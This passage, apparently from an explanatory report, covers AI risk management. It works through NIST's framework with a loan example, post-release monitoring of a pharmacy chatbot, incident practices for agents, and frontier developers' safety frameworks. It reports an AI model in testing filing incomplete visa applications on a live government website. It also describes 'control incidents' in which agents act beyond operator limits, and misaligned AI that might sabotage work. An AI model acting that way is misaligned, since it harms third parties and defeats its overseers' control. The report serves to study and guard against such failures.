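The formula also shows that small changes could push the lender over its tolerance. With 100 errors a month, the checkers must catch at least 60% of them to stay within the tolerance of 40. If the number of applications rose above about 26,700, the lender would exceed its tolerance even if the assistant and the checkers performed exactly as before. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of applications would avoid this, but a growing lender could then wrongly refuse more people every year and stay within its tolerance.

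A total doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 20 of the 30 people are over 65, although only a tenth of applicants are. The total is still below 40, but the lender may be breaking the law. Measure 2.11 therefore covers fairness and bias as a separate topic, and the lender needs to break its results down by group.

Under Measure 2.4, the system's behaviour should be "monitored when in production", which means once real people depend on it. This is harder than testing before launch because underwriters cannot review 6,000 refusals every month. Rechecking a random sample of 200 of the 5,930 refusals that the checkers let stand would not reliably reveal even a doubling of errors. The sample would contain about one wrong refusal if 30 of the 5,930 were wrong and about two if 60 were, a difference nobody could tell from chance.

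The lender finds a better method: each month it mixes 200 old applications, all known to have been wrongly refused, into the checkers' work without telling them which ones they are. Checkers who catch 70% of errors will reverse about 140 of these, compared with about 80 for checkers who catch 40%. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. This method measures only the checkers, so every three months the underwriters also recheck a much larger batch of the assistant's decisions.

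Complaints help too. Measure 3.3 covers ways for users and affected people to report problems and appeal, and the lender prints a phone number for appeals on every refusal letter. But the lender should not rely on the number of calls, because many qualified applicants who are refused will assume the decision was correct and never call.

### Manage: launching, watching and switching off

Under Manage, people with authority use the results to decide whether the system does what it is meant to do and whether the organisation should go ahead with it (Manage 1.1). The organisation can reduce each serious risk, avoid it by not using the system that way, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. A transfer, such as the hospital's insurance, may protect only the organisation.

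The lender launches the assistant and, under Manage 1.4, records the residual risk of 30 wrongful refusals a month, so that anyone who later takes over the system knows what risk the lender accepted.

Manage 4.1 calls for organizations to implement plans for monitoring AI systems after deployment. The plans should include elements such as user feedback, appeals, a way to override the system and a response to incidents. Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose results are "inconsistent with intended use", and for people who understand that they are responsible for doing this.

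Those words don't specify when results are bad enough to act on, so the lender sets a threshold. If the estimated number of wrongful refusals exceeds 40 in any month, the head of risk suspends the assistant within two working days and the loan officers take over.

For three months the checkers catch about 70% of the planted errors. Then two checkers leave, and the team's manager cuts the time for checking each refusal from ten minutes to five. In month four the checkers reverse only 80 of the 200 planted refusals, or 40%. The assistant is still wrongly refusing 100 people a month, but now 60 of them get a refusal letter. That is above the limit of 40, so the head of risk suspends the assistant.

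The software had not changed. If the lender had monitored only the assistant's error rate, it would have seen a steady 0.5% and concluded that nothing was wrong. This is one reason the framework treats risk as coming from the whole setting where people use an AI system. NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend on people and organisations as well as code.

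Suspending the assistant helps applicants here because the loan officers alone wrongly refuse about 35 people, compared with 60 under the hurried check. If they wrongly refused 80, suspension would make things worse. The lender could make this choice only because it had kept its loan officers and had measured in advance how many people they wrongly refuse without the assistant. Under Manage 2.1, organisations should consider such fallbacks, described as "viable non-AI alternative systems".

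The lender then has to decide what to do for the people it has already refused. It knows that about 60 of the refusals in month four were wrong, but it must go back through nearly 6,000 files to find out which ones. Under Manage 4.3, it should also tell the people affected. It can restart the assistant once the checkers again have their ten minutes and have passed another test with planted errors.

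### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The framework also describes what organisations should be looking for when they measure a system. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- **Valid and reliable.** The system does what it is meant to do and keeps doing it. NIST treats this as the basis for the rest.
- **Safe.** It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
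- **Secure and resilient.** It withstands attacks and unexpected changes, and recovers from them.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People can find out what the system did, and somebody answers for it.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can learn how the system reached a result and what that result means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced.** It protects personal information and people's control over it.
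- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The bias may come from the data, from society, or from the way people read the results.

The framework acknowledges that these can conflict and that organisations will usually have to make trade-offs. It gives few instructions on how to make them, and the lender soon has to make several.

One tradeoff is between accuracy and explanation. Suppose that, before anyone checks the decisions, a simple points system would wrongly refuse 120 people a month and the AI assistant would wrongly refuse 100. But the points system gives every applicant an exact reason, such as "income too low by $200 a month". Someone whose income the lender had recorded wrongly could spot the mistake and appeal. If enough people did so, the less accurate points system could end up with fewer wrongful refusals.

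Fairness can conflict with privacy. To find out whether the assistant refuses qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones, the lender needs to know applicants' race, but US law generally stops lenders from asking, with exceptions such as mortgages. Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but these estimates are often wrong for individuals, and some applicants would object to a lender making them. The lender also has little data on small groups of applicants, and the framework warns that when data are scarce, techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects fairness.

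Transparency can also weaken security. A full explanation of how the assistant reads payslips would help honest applicants submit the right documents while making it easier for fraudsters to forge payslips.

The lender can't resolve these conflicts by scoring each characteristic out of ten and adding up the scores, because a high score for security doesn't help someone who was refused a loan over their age. The framework mostly helps the lender notice the conflicts and record who decided them and why. An auditor or judge can use that record later, but the framework doesn't tell the lender which choice is right.

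### Profiles and the Playbook

The framework covers every sector and every kind of AI, so its statements are very general. NIST makes them more specific in two main ways.

A profile is a version of the framework adapted to one technology or sector, or to one organisation's needs. A group of lenders might write one for consumer credit, picking out the subcategories that matter most and explaining how each applies to a loan. An organisation can also write a profile of what it does now and another of what it wants to do, then compare them to find the gaps. The framework does not set a template for profiles.

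The Generative AI Profile is the best-known example. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
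- problems in how people and AI work together
- damage to the integrity of information, for instance through disinformation
- weaknesses in information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- faults that enter through suppliers' models and data

The profile suggests more than 200 actions and ties each to a subcategory. Under Manage 2.4, for example, it suggests that organisations set criteria for deactivating a system in line with their risk tolerance, and review those criteria regularly. The lender set such a criterion when it chose 40 as its trigger. Two of the 12 risks also fit the lender's situation. The assistant might invent a missed payment, and checkers who see it get most cases right might start to approve its refusals without reading them.

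The Playbook accompanies the whole framework. For each subcategory, it explains the idea, suggests actions, lists questions for the organisation to answer in its records, and points to further reading. It is also voluntary, and NIST does not intend anyone to follow all of it. The entry on risk tolerance gives advice on how to set a tolerance but does not provide a figure.

Groups outside NIST can write profiles too. Dhiman mentions outside proposals for a profile on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Specialists can write guidance on a new technology without waiting for NIST to revise the main text, which makes the framework easier to keep up to date. However, two profiles on the same subject could give different advice, and a company could pick the easier one.

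### What the framework leaves to its users

The framework sets no acceptable level of risk, specifies no test that a system must pass, and carries no penalty. NIST does not certify that anyone follows it. Another lender could set its tolerance at 400 wrongful refusals a month instead of 40, document the number, and follow the framework equally well.

NIST doesn't set a risk tolerance because it considers acceptable risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific", and dependent on laws, norms and an organisation's priorities. The framework has to suit a hospital, a bank and a toy maker, and NIST aims at "providing flexibility to organizations of all sizes". The framework also prescribes no tests, and NIST notes that experts don't yet agree on reliable ways to measure many AI risks. It carries no penalties because Congress asked for a voluntary framework.

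Under the EU's AI Act, Dhiman explains, a system's risk level depends mostly on whether its purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance. Judging people's creditworthiness is on that list. Under the NIST framework, a lender instead works out the risk from its own circumstances and measurements. Unlike a list, this approach can distinguish a careful lender from a careless one, but only if the careless lender measures honestly.

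Critics answer that someone always sets the tolerance, and that it shouldn't be the party that profits from a high one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* makes a version of this argument for the most capable models, proposing that regulators ideally set tolerances through a democratic process. The argument also applies to the lender, because the people wrongly refused had no say in choosing the number 40.

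Suppose a checker costs $40 an hour and the lender makes $500 on a typical loan. At ten minutes each, checking a month's 6,000 refusals takes 1,000 hours and costs $40,000. The checkers find 70 loans that should have been approved, which make the lender $35,000, so it loses $5,000 a month on the checks. At five minutes each, the checks cost $20,000 and the checkers find only 40 such loans, which make $20,000, so the lender breaks even. Hurrying the checkers saves the lender $5,000 a month, but 30 more people a month are wrongly refused a loan.

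After the bad result in month four, the lender could also raise its tolerance to 60 and keep the assistant running. The framework doesn't forbid this. The lender would have to document the change, and an executive would have to take responsibility for it, which might embarrass the company if the records became public. That is a weak restraint on a lender that has no regulator, faces no lawsuits and doesn't interest journalists.

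One passage of the framework is firmer. It says that if severe harm is already happening, serious harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. But the organisation itself judges whether any of these conditions applies.

NIST is right that no single limit could suit every use of AI, and a poor one might do damage. If a federal document allowed 40 wrongful refusals per 20,000 loan applications, a lender with ten might become less careful. But differences in risk between uses are a reason to set different limits, and don't show that companies should choose them alone. A banking regulator could set a limit for loans, and a health regulator could set one for sepsis alarms. The lender could then put the NIST framework's procedures to better use by following them to meet the regulator's limit.

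For an organisation that already wants to prevent harm, the amount of work is a bigger problem than the lack of fixed limits. The lender needed underwriters, a statistician and six months of planning for one assistant. A company with five employees cannot do all that. The framework lets it do less, but doesn't define how much is enough.

### The draft revision and the new name

NIST meant the framework to be a "living document" and is now revising it, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

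The instruction's clearest target in version 1.0 is the category Govern 3, which opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, is a less obvious target. Misinformation comes up mainly in the Generative AI Profile. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias in AI systems, and the lender would have to avoid discrimination in any case, because a statute requires it.

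In April 2026 NIST published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, which includes services such as electricity and water. A lender can suspend its AI assistant for two days with little harm to anyone but itself and the applicants who have to wait. The operator of a power grid may have no safe way to switch off a system that balances supply and demand, so it needs a different plan for deactivation.

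NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026, as Special Publication 2400-101, and is taking comments until 8 February 2027. Version 1.0 remains the current version, although several websites wrongly reported earlier in 2026 that version 2.0 was finished.

According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), NIST's draft update keeps the framework's four functions and 72 subcategories. Organisations that already use version 1.0 will not need to change much. The draft gives more attention to generative AI and AI agents, explains more clearly who does what, and ties the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life. It also puts more emphasis on using risk management to gain the benefits of AI.

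Agents would make the lender's job much harder. Its present assistant can only approve or refuse, so the lender can count the wrongful refusals. An agent might also email applicants for more documents, correct their records and arrange the payment. It could then harm applicants without refusing them, for example by sending their bank statements to the wrong address. The lender would have to return to Map and list these actions before it could decide what to measure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) offers separate voluntary advice on incidents involving agents in training and testing.

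The draft is titled the "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", or SI RMF 2.0. The name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in official documents other than statutes, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

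The name can mislead readers, because AI researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. In the draft framework, the lender's loan assistant counts as super intelligence, and so would a much simpler program that predicts which borrowers will pay late. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

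## How can harms that testing missed be caught after release?

The NIST framework calls on organisations to keep monitoring an AI system once people depend on it, but lets them choose how. Even careful testing misses harms that are rare or arise only after release. Monitoring can catch many of these, but it produces false alarms, takes staff time and intrudes on users' privacy.

### Why testing before release is not enough

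Suppose a pharmacy chain plans a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. Pharmacists ask it 300 test questions and find no dangerous answers. This doesn't show that the chatbot is safe, because one that answered 1% of questions dangerously would still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

If each answer has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

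$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes every test, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of tests. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the limit is about 1%, so a chatbot used a million times a day could pass them all and still fail 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tests.

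The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. For example, 300 rewordings of one question about ibuprofen are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to 300.

Now suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. The 300 tests will miss this fault about 97% of the time. In its first month the chatbot has 100,000 conversations and gives ten dangerous answers on average, but the pharmacy may not hear about any of them. If customers report one case in ten, each conversation has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a report, and the chance of at least one report that month is:

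$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The pharmacy would therefore receive no reports more than a third of the time, and might conclude that the chatbot was safe. If the pharmacy made reporting easier and customers reported three cases in ten, the chance of at least one report would rise to 95%. Easier reporting would probably cost much less than another 29,700 tests, but it would reveal the fault only after customers had received dangerous answers.

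Testing misses other harms because they arise only after release. A manufacturer might double the strength of a tablet, so that following the chatbot's advice to take two causes an overdose. Customers might start asking about their pets, and a dose of paracetamol that is safe for a person can kill a cat.

People also come to rely on a system that is usually right. At first, customers might check nine in ten of a chatbot's answers with a pharmacist, but a year later only five in ten. If the chatbot gives ten dangerous answers a month, the number that nobody checks rises from one to five. Testing the chatbot on its own would not reveal this increase, because its answers are no worse than before.

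### Indicators and drift

To monitor the chatbot, the pharmacy needs indicators, which are numbers that tend to change when harm becomes more likely. The most direct one is the share of answers in a random sample that a pharmacist judges dangerous. But if one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a pharmacist who reads 1,000 answers a month will find no dangerous ones in about nine months out of ten. So the pharmacy also tracks less direct indicators that are easier to measure, such as how often customers complain and how often the chatbot tells them to speak to a pharmacist.

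Drift is a change in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy after release. Staff can detect it by comparing recent numbers with those from a period when they had checked that the system was acceptable. Suppose the chatbot has 25,000 conversations a week and normally refers 8% of them, or 2,000, to a pharmacist. The pharmacy sets an alarm for any week with fewer than 1,870 referrals, which would happen by chance less than once in ten years. If an update by the model's supplier cut the referral rate to 7.5%, this alarm would take about two weeks on average to go off. An alarm set at 1,915 would usually go off within the first week or two, but would also give a false alarm about once a year.

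Real numbers vary more than this, because customers ask different questions in flu season than in July. The pharmacy should base its alarm levels on its own past data. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, suggest setting the level from the most unusual readings in an acceptable baseline period. If staff can stage some harmful events, they can instead choose a level that balances false alarms, missed events and delay.

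A drift alarm only shows that something has changed. The chatbot may be making fewer referrals because it has become better at answering simple questions. And if it has given the wrong dose for one drug since launch, drift detection won't catch the error, because nothing has changed. So the pharmacy still needs people to judge some of the answers. Banerjee and Raju describe a method by Zhang and colleagues for getting more out of this limited human review. It combines many automatic judgements with a small number known to be correct, while limiting the rate of false alarms.

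### False alarms and missed harms

The pharmacy could also run a second AI model that reads every conversation and flags any that look dangerous, so a pharmacist can review them and call the customer. The pharmacy has to choose how readily the model flags a conversation. The table compares two settings for a month with 100,000 conversations, ten of them dangerous, assuming each review takes two minutes.

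| Setting | Dangerous answers flagged | Dangerous answers missed | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of dangerous and 1% of harmless conversations | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 34 hours |
| Strict: flags 60% of dangerous and 0.1% of harmless conversations | 6 | 4 | about 100 | 4 hours |

Dangerous answers are so rare that even a monitor that is right about 99% of harmless conversations produces more than 100 false alarms for every real one. The sensitive setting takes about 30 more hours of review and catches three more dangerous answers. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, each extra dangerous answer caught costs about $400, which is cheap if the answer could put someone in hospital.

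But this assumes reviewers stay alert. A pharmacist who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. If tired reviewers overlook a third of the dangerous answers flagged under the sensitive setting, they catch six, no more than alert reviewers would catch under the strict setting. The pharmacy can check whether reviewers are still alert as the lender did, by planting known errors among the cases.

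Alarm levels should also depend on how severe the harm could be. A single credible report that a customer was hospitalised should start an investigation immediately, but a small fall in referrals can wait for a second week of data.

### Staged release, investigation and rollback

In a staged release, an organisation gives a new system to a few users first and expands only if the results are acceptable. The pharmacy might start with 1,000 conversations in a few towns and have pharmacists read all of them. If 1% of answers were dangerous, the pharmacists would almost certainly notice. If the rate were one in 10,000, they would have a 90% chance of seeing none. Staged release is good at catching common faults before they reach many people, but it doesn't replace long-term monitoring for rare ones. It also lets the pharmacy compare towns with and without the new version. Flu season affects every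 town, so a change that appears only in the towns with the new version probably comes from that version.

When a report arrives, investigators need to know what the customer asked, what the chatbot answered, which version was running and which sources it used. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators may have to ask it 100 times to reproduce the failure. They should also search earlier conversations, because one complaint about a wrong dose may lead them to 40 other customers who received the same advice and need to be called.

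Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system. It works only if the organisation has kept that version running or can restart it quickly, and if someone on duty has the authority to switch back. It also helps only when a change to the system caused the problem. If a manufacturer has doubled the strength of a tablet, for example, the old version of a pharmacy's AI system will give the same wrong dose as the new one. The pharmacy would do better to block questions about that medicine until it has corrected the information.

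The findings then go back into the risk assessment. Suppose the pharmacy had assumed no more than ten dangerous answers a month, and it receives two reports in the first month. If customers report one case in ten, the best estimate is 20 dangerous answers. But with only two reports, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 70, and the one-in-ten figure is itself a guess. The pharmacy has good reason to investigate further, for example by having pharmacists read more conversations about the medicines involved, but it can't yet conclude that its original assumption was wrong.

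Staff should add each failure to the tests for the next version. If the new version passes them, the known failures have been fixed, but there may be others.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

This monitoring depends on keeping and reading conversations in which people discuss their health. Investigators can use a log to find 40 customers who received a wrong dose, but anyone who steals it can learn which customers take antidepressants or HIV medication. If customers know that staff may read their questions, some will not ask about addiction or sexual health, and may go without advice.

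The pharmacy can reduce these drawbacks, but usually by making monitoring less effective. Removing names protects customers, but then nobody can call those who received dangerous advice. Deleting logs after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but if a harm takes three months to appear, the record of what caused it will be gone. A reasonable compromise is to store names separately, let only investigators reconnect them to conversations, and keep flagged conversations longer than the rest. With automated review on the sensitive setting, staff also read about 1,000 conversations a month instead of 100,000, although the software still processes all of them.

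### CENTRY: turning monitoring data into a risk estimate

Most monitors raise an alarm when a number crosses a limit. In November 2026, Banerjee and Raju proposed CENTRY, a mathematical model that is meant to continuously estimate how risky a system is and where the risk comes from, and suggest what to do about it.

CENTRY takes as input everything the AI system receives and does, plus a record of its own earlier interventions. It needs some way to intervene, such as disconnecting a data source or replacing the model, but it doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. Developers can train it on past cases in which investigators found evidence of what caused a behaviour.

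Banerjee and Raju illustrate the method with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. It works as follows.

1. **Predict.** From earlier conversations, CENTRY gives a 96% probability that the next answer will be cautious, for example by citing a source or recommending review. It gives a 4% probability to a confident answer with no source and no such recommendation.
2. **Measure surprise.** A clinician asks about combining two medicines, and the assistant replies that no special monitoring is necessary. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability CENTRY had given to what happened, so here it is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2. That exceeds the alarm level of 2.5, and CENTRY flags the conversation for investigation.
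3. **Explain.** CENTRY estimates three hidden quantities that stand for risk from the system's data, hardware and model. It expresses each as a rating between 0 and 1. The rating for data is 0.977, far above its limit of 0.3, while the other two are below their limits.
4. **Intervene.** Because the rating for data is above 0.9, CENTRY disconnects a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the rating will fall to about 0.02.
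5. **Learn.** CENTRY updates its predictions and its rules for intervening, and the cycle starts again.

CENTRY calculates the ratings for every conversation, including unsurprising ones. This matters because a harmful answer may be typical of the system.

Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration and have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. They prove more than two dozen theorems, including limits on false alarms and detection time, but each depends on assumptions that users would have to check for their own system. They propose testing CENTRY by worsening the data, hardware or model one at a time to see whether the right rating rises, then comparing the results of its interventions with those of doing nothing.

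The biggest difficulty is interpreting the ratings. In the example, 0.977 is the probability that a hidden quantity is above zero, and it doesn't show how many patients the assistant might injure or how badly. Linking the rating to injuries requires good data on actual harm, which most organisations lack. Bad data and a bad model can also produce the same answers, so CENTRY could misidentify the cause. And because it keeps updating its measure of what is normal, it might start to treat a slow decline as normal. Its separate, slowly changing risk estimates are meant to distinguish lasting problems from passing ones, but only experiments can show whether they do. For now, a pharmacy would be better off using simple indicators and having a pharmacist read a sample of the assistant's answers.

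### Official advice on incidents

Unlike the chatbot, an AI agent can take actions, so monitoring has to be able to stop it quickly. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
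| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence. 6. Contain and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Inform the public. |

The first practice includes giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and building ways to stop them quickly. Organisations should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security settings. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load. An approved list that left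 out the live website would have prevented this. Under the second practice, organisations set criteria for incident severity, run drills and create a channel for outsiders to report problems.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to the paper, they are especially relevant to models that developers have not yet released or have given weaker safeguards. Deployers can use them too.

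The ten practices focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. They also cover near-misses, which could foreseeably have become such incidents. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, that doesn't count, because the agent was following an instruction. A wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot normally wouldn't count either, because the chatbot was doing its assigned job badly. An organisation could therefore follow all ten practices and still miss the most ordinary ways AI harms people.

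In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's advice leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST does advise organisations to work with affected parties and accept reports from them. But because the advice is voluntary, a company whose systems an agent has entered may still depend on the developer being willing to disclose the intrusion.

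NIST has also looked at a wider range of incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants, and in November it published their views as Internal Report (IR) 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the main areas where work remains:

- updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents
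- new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

NIST last revised its general incident-response guide in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), but that guide covers cybersecurity, and a chatbot can give a wrong drug dose without being attacked. NIST plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety, according to slides from its *AI Incident Management* workshop. Harms that affect one person at a time, such as a wrongful loan refusal, may therefore get less attention.

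Unclear responsibility is probably the most serious of these gaps for an ordinary deployer. When the pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose, the customer knows about the injury, the pharmacy has the conversation, and the supplier knows it changed the model the night before. None of them can work out what happened unless they have agreed in advance to share this information.

### What public incident databases can and cannot show

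The pharmacy can learn from other organisations' incidents about failures it has not yet had. Two public collections are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and experts, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs to give policymakers evidence on the harm AI does.

These collections can show that a kind of harm has happened, and often how. Even one well-documented case disproves a claim that that kind of harm cannot happen. Before launch, the pharmacy could look up cases of chatbots giving bad medical advice and turn them into test questions.

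AI incident databases can't show how often harm happens per use, because they contain neither the total number of harms nor the total number of uses. Suppose AI causes 10,000 injuries in each of two years, while use triples. If a database records 1% of the injuries in the first year and 2% in the second, its count doubles from 100 to 200, even though the number of injuries hasn't changed and the rate per use has fallen by two-thirds. Growing media interest alone could cause that increase in recorded injuries.

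The count also depends on what the editors include. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows incident 1,697, in which a California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. This is a serious abuse that belongs in a study of misuse, but it reveals little about whether the system read the plates correctly, so anyone measuring how often AI systems malfunction would have to leave it out.

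Researchers at MIT use an AI model to sort the database's incidents into 13 types of harm and rate how severe each was. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The database still lacks incidents that nobody submitted, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that users should treat trends as only indicative. The severity ratings also leave out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

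Severe incidents can go unreported too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing arrangements, including legal reporting requirements in some places, do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. The public learned of several recent cases only because researchers, government evaluators or the companies involved chose to disclose them.

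Reports from developers would still leave out many systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models, which anyone can download and run. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer usually has no logs to monitor and can't roll the model back, so a victim's report may be the only sign that something went wrong.

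## How do developers of the most capable models manage risk in advance?

Monitoring after release comes too late for harms that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic. The companies that build the most capable models therefore publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will handle such risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write one, and California and the EU have since imposed legal duties based on the same idea.

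*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous task, the company applies safeguards it chose beforehand, and more dangerous abilities trigger stricter safeguards. As with the lender's limit on wrongful refusals, choosing beforehand matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is acceptable.

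### One commitment from start to finish

OpenAI went through each step of such a commitment in 2026 with a model called Astra. The threat was cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself by speeding up AI research.

Each danger has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Some governments and criminal groups already employ people with these skills, but a Critical model could supply the same skills to anyone able to use it without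 restrictions.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers typically give it practice systems to attack and count how often it succeeds. A success is easy to interpret, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. Suppose a model breaks into a practice system on 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who lets it try 20 times has a good chance of at least one success:

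$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

In the change log for its own framework, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that some tests were not designed to leave the safety margin its policy called for. That margin was meant to allow for models becoming more capable before the next round of testing. Anthropic said it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

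On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might be Critical and began using software tools to monitor every use of it, including by its own researchers. It confirmed the designation only on 1 September, after more tests. The Decoder explains that OpenAI's safeguards must be in place before deployment for a High model, but during development for a Critical one.

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice the halt was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met new security requirements, while "a significant number" of tasks stayed on hold. OpenAI was still defining some of those requirements that month, so it decided part of its response after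 it could already see the Critical threshold approaching.

The last two steps are to judge the residual risk and decide on release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the company's management decides. The group's task is much harder than the lender's comparison of 30 with 40, because OpenAI's framework contains no figure for how much risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable. OpenAI released Astra, and by November 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking an updated public version.

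### Three companies' plans

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar structures in 2025 but have since diverged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the most recent of the three and has changed the most from earlier versions.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
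|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Thresholds | High and Critical for each risk | Four, two of them for weapons | "Critical capability levels", with earlier warning alerts |
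| Safeguards | Before deployment at High, during development at Critical | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release |
| Who decides | Management, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and a trust | Internal governance bodies |
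| Room to depart | If a rival has released a similar model | No promise to follow the industry recommendations alone | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

"Misaligned" AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for this risk applies when companies rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, because a misaligned system might sabotage their work and so make a later global catastrophe more likely.

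Anthropic defines its thresholds more precisely than most. Its lower threshold for weapons applies to models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one applies to models that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team designing a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The two thresholds need different safeguards because a rich, skilled team will try much harder to bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their test results hard to compare.

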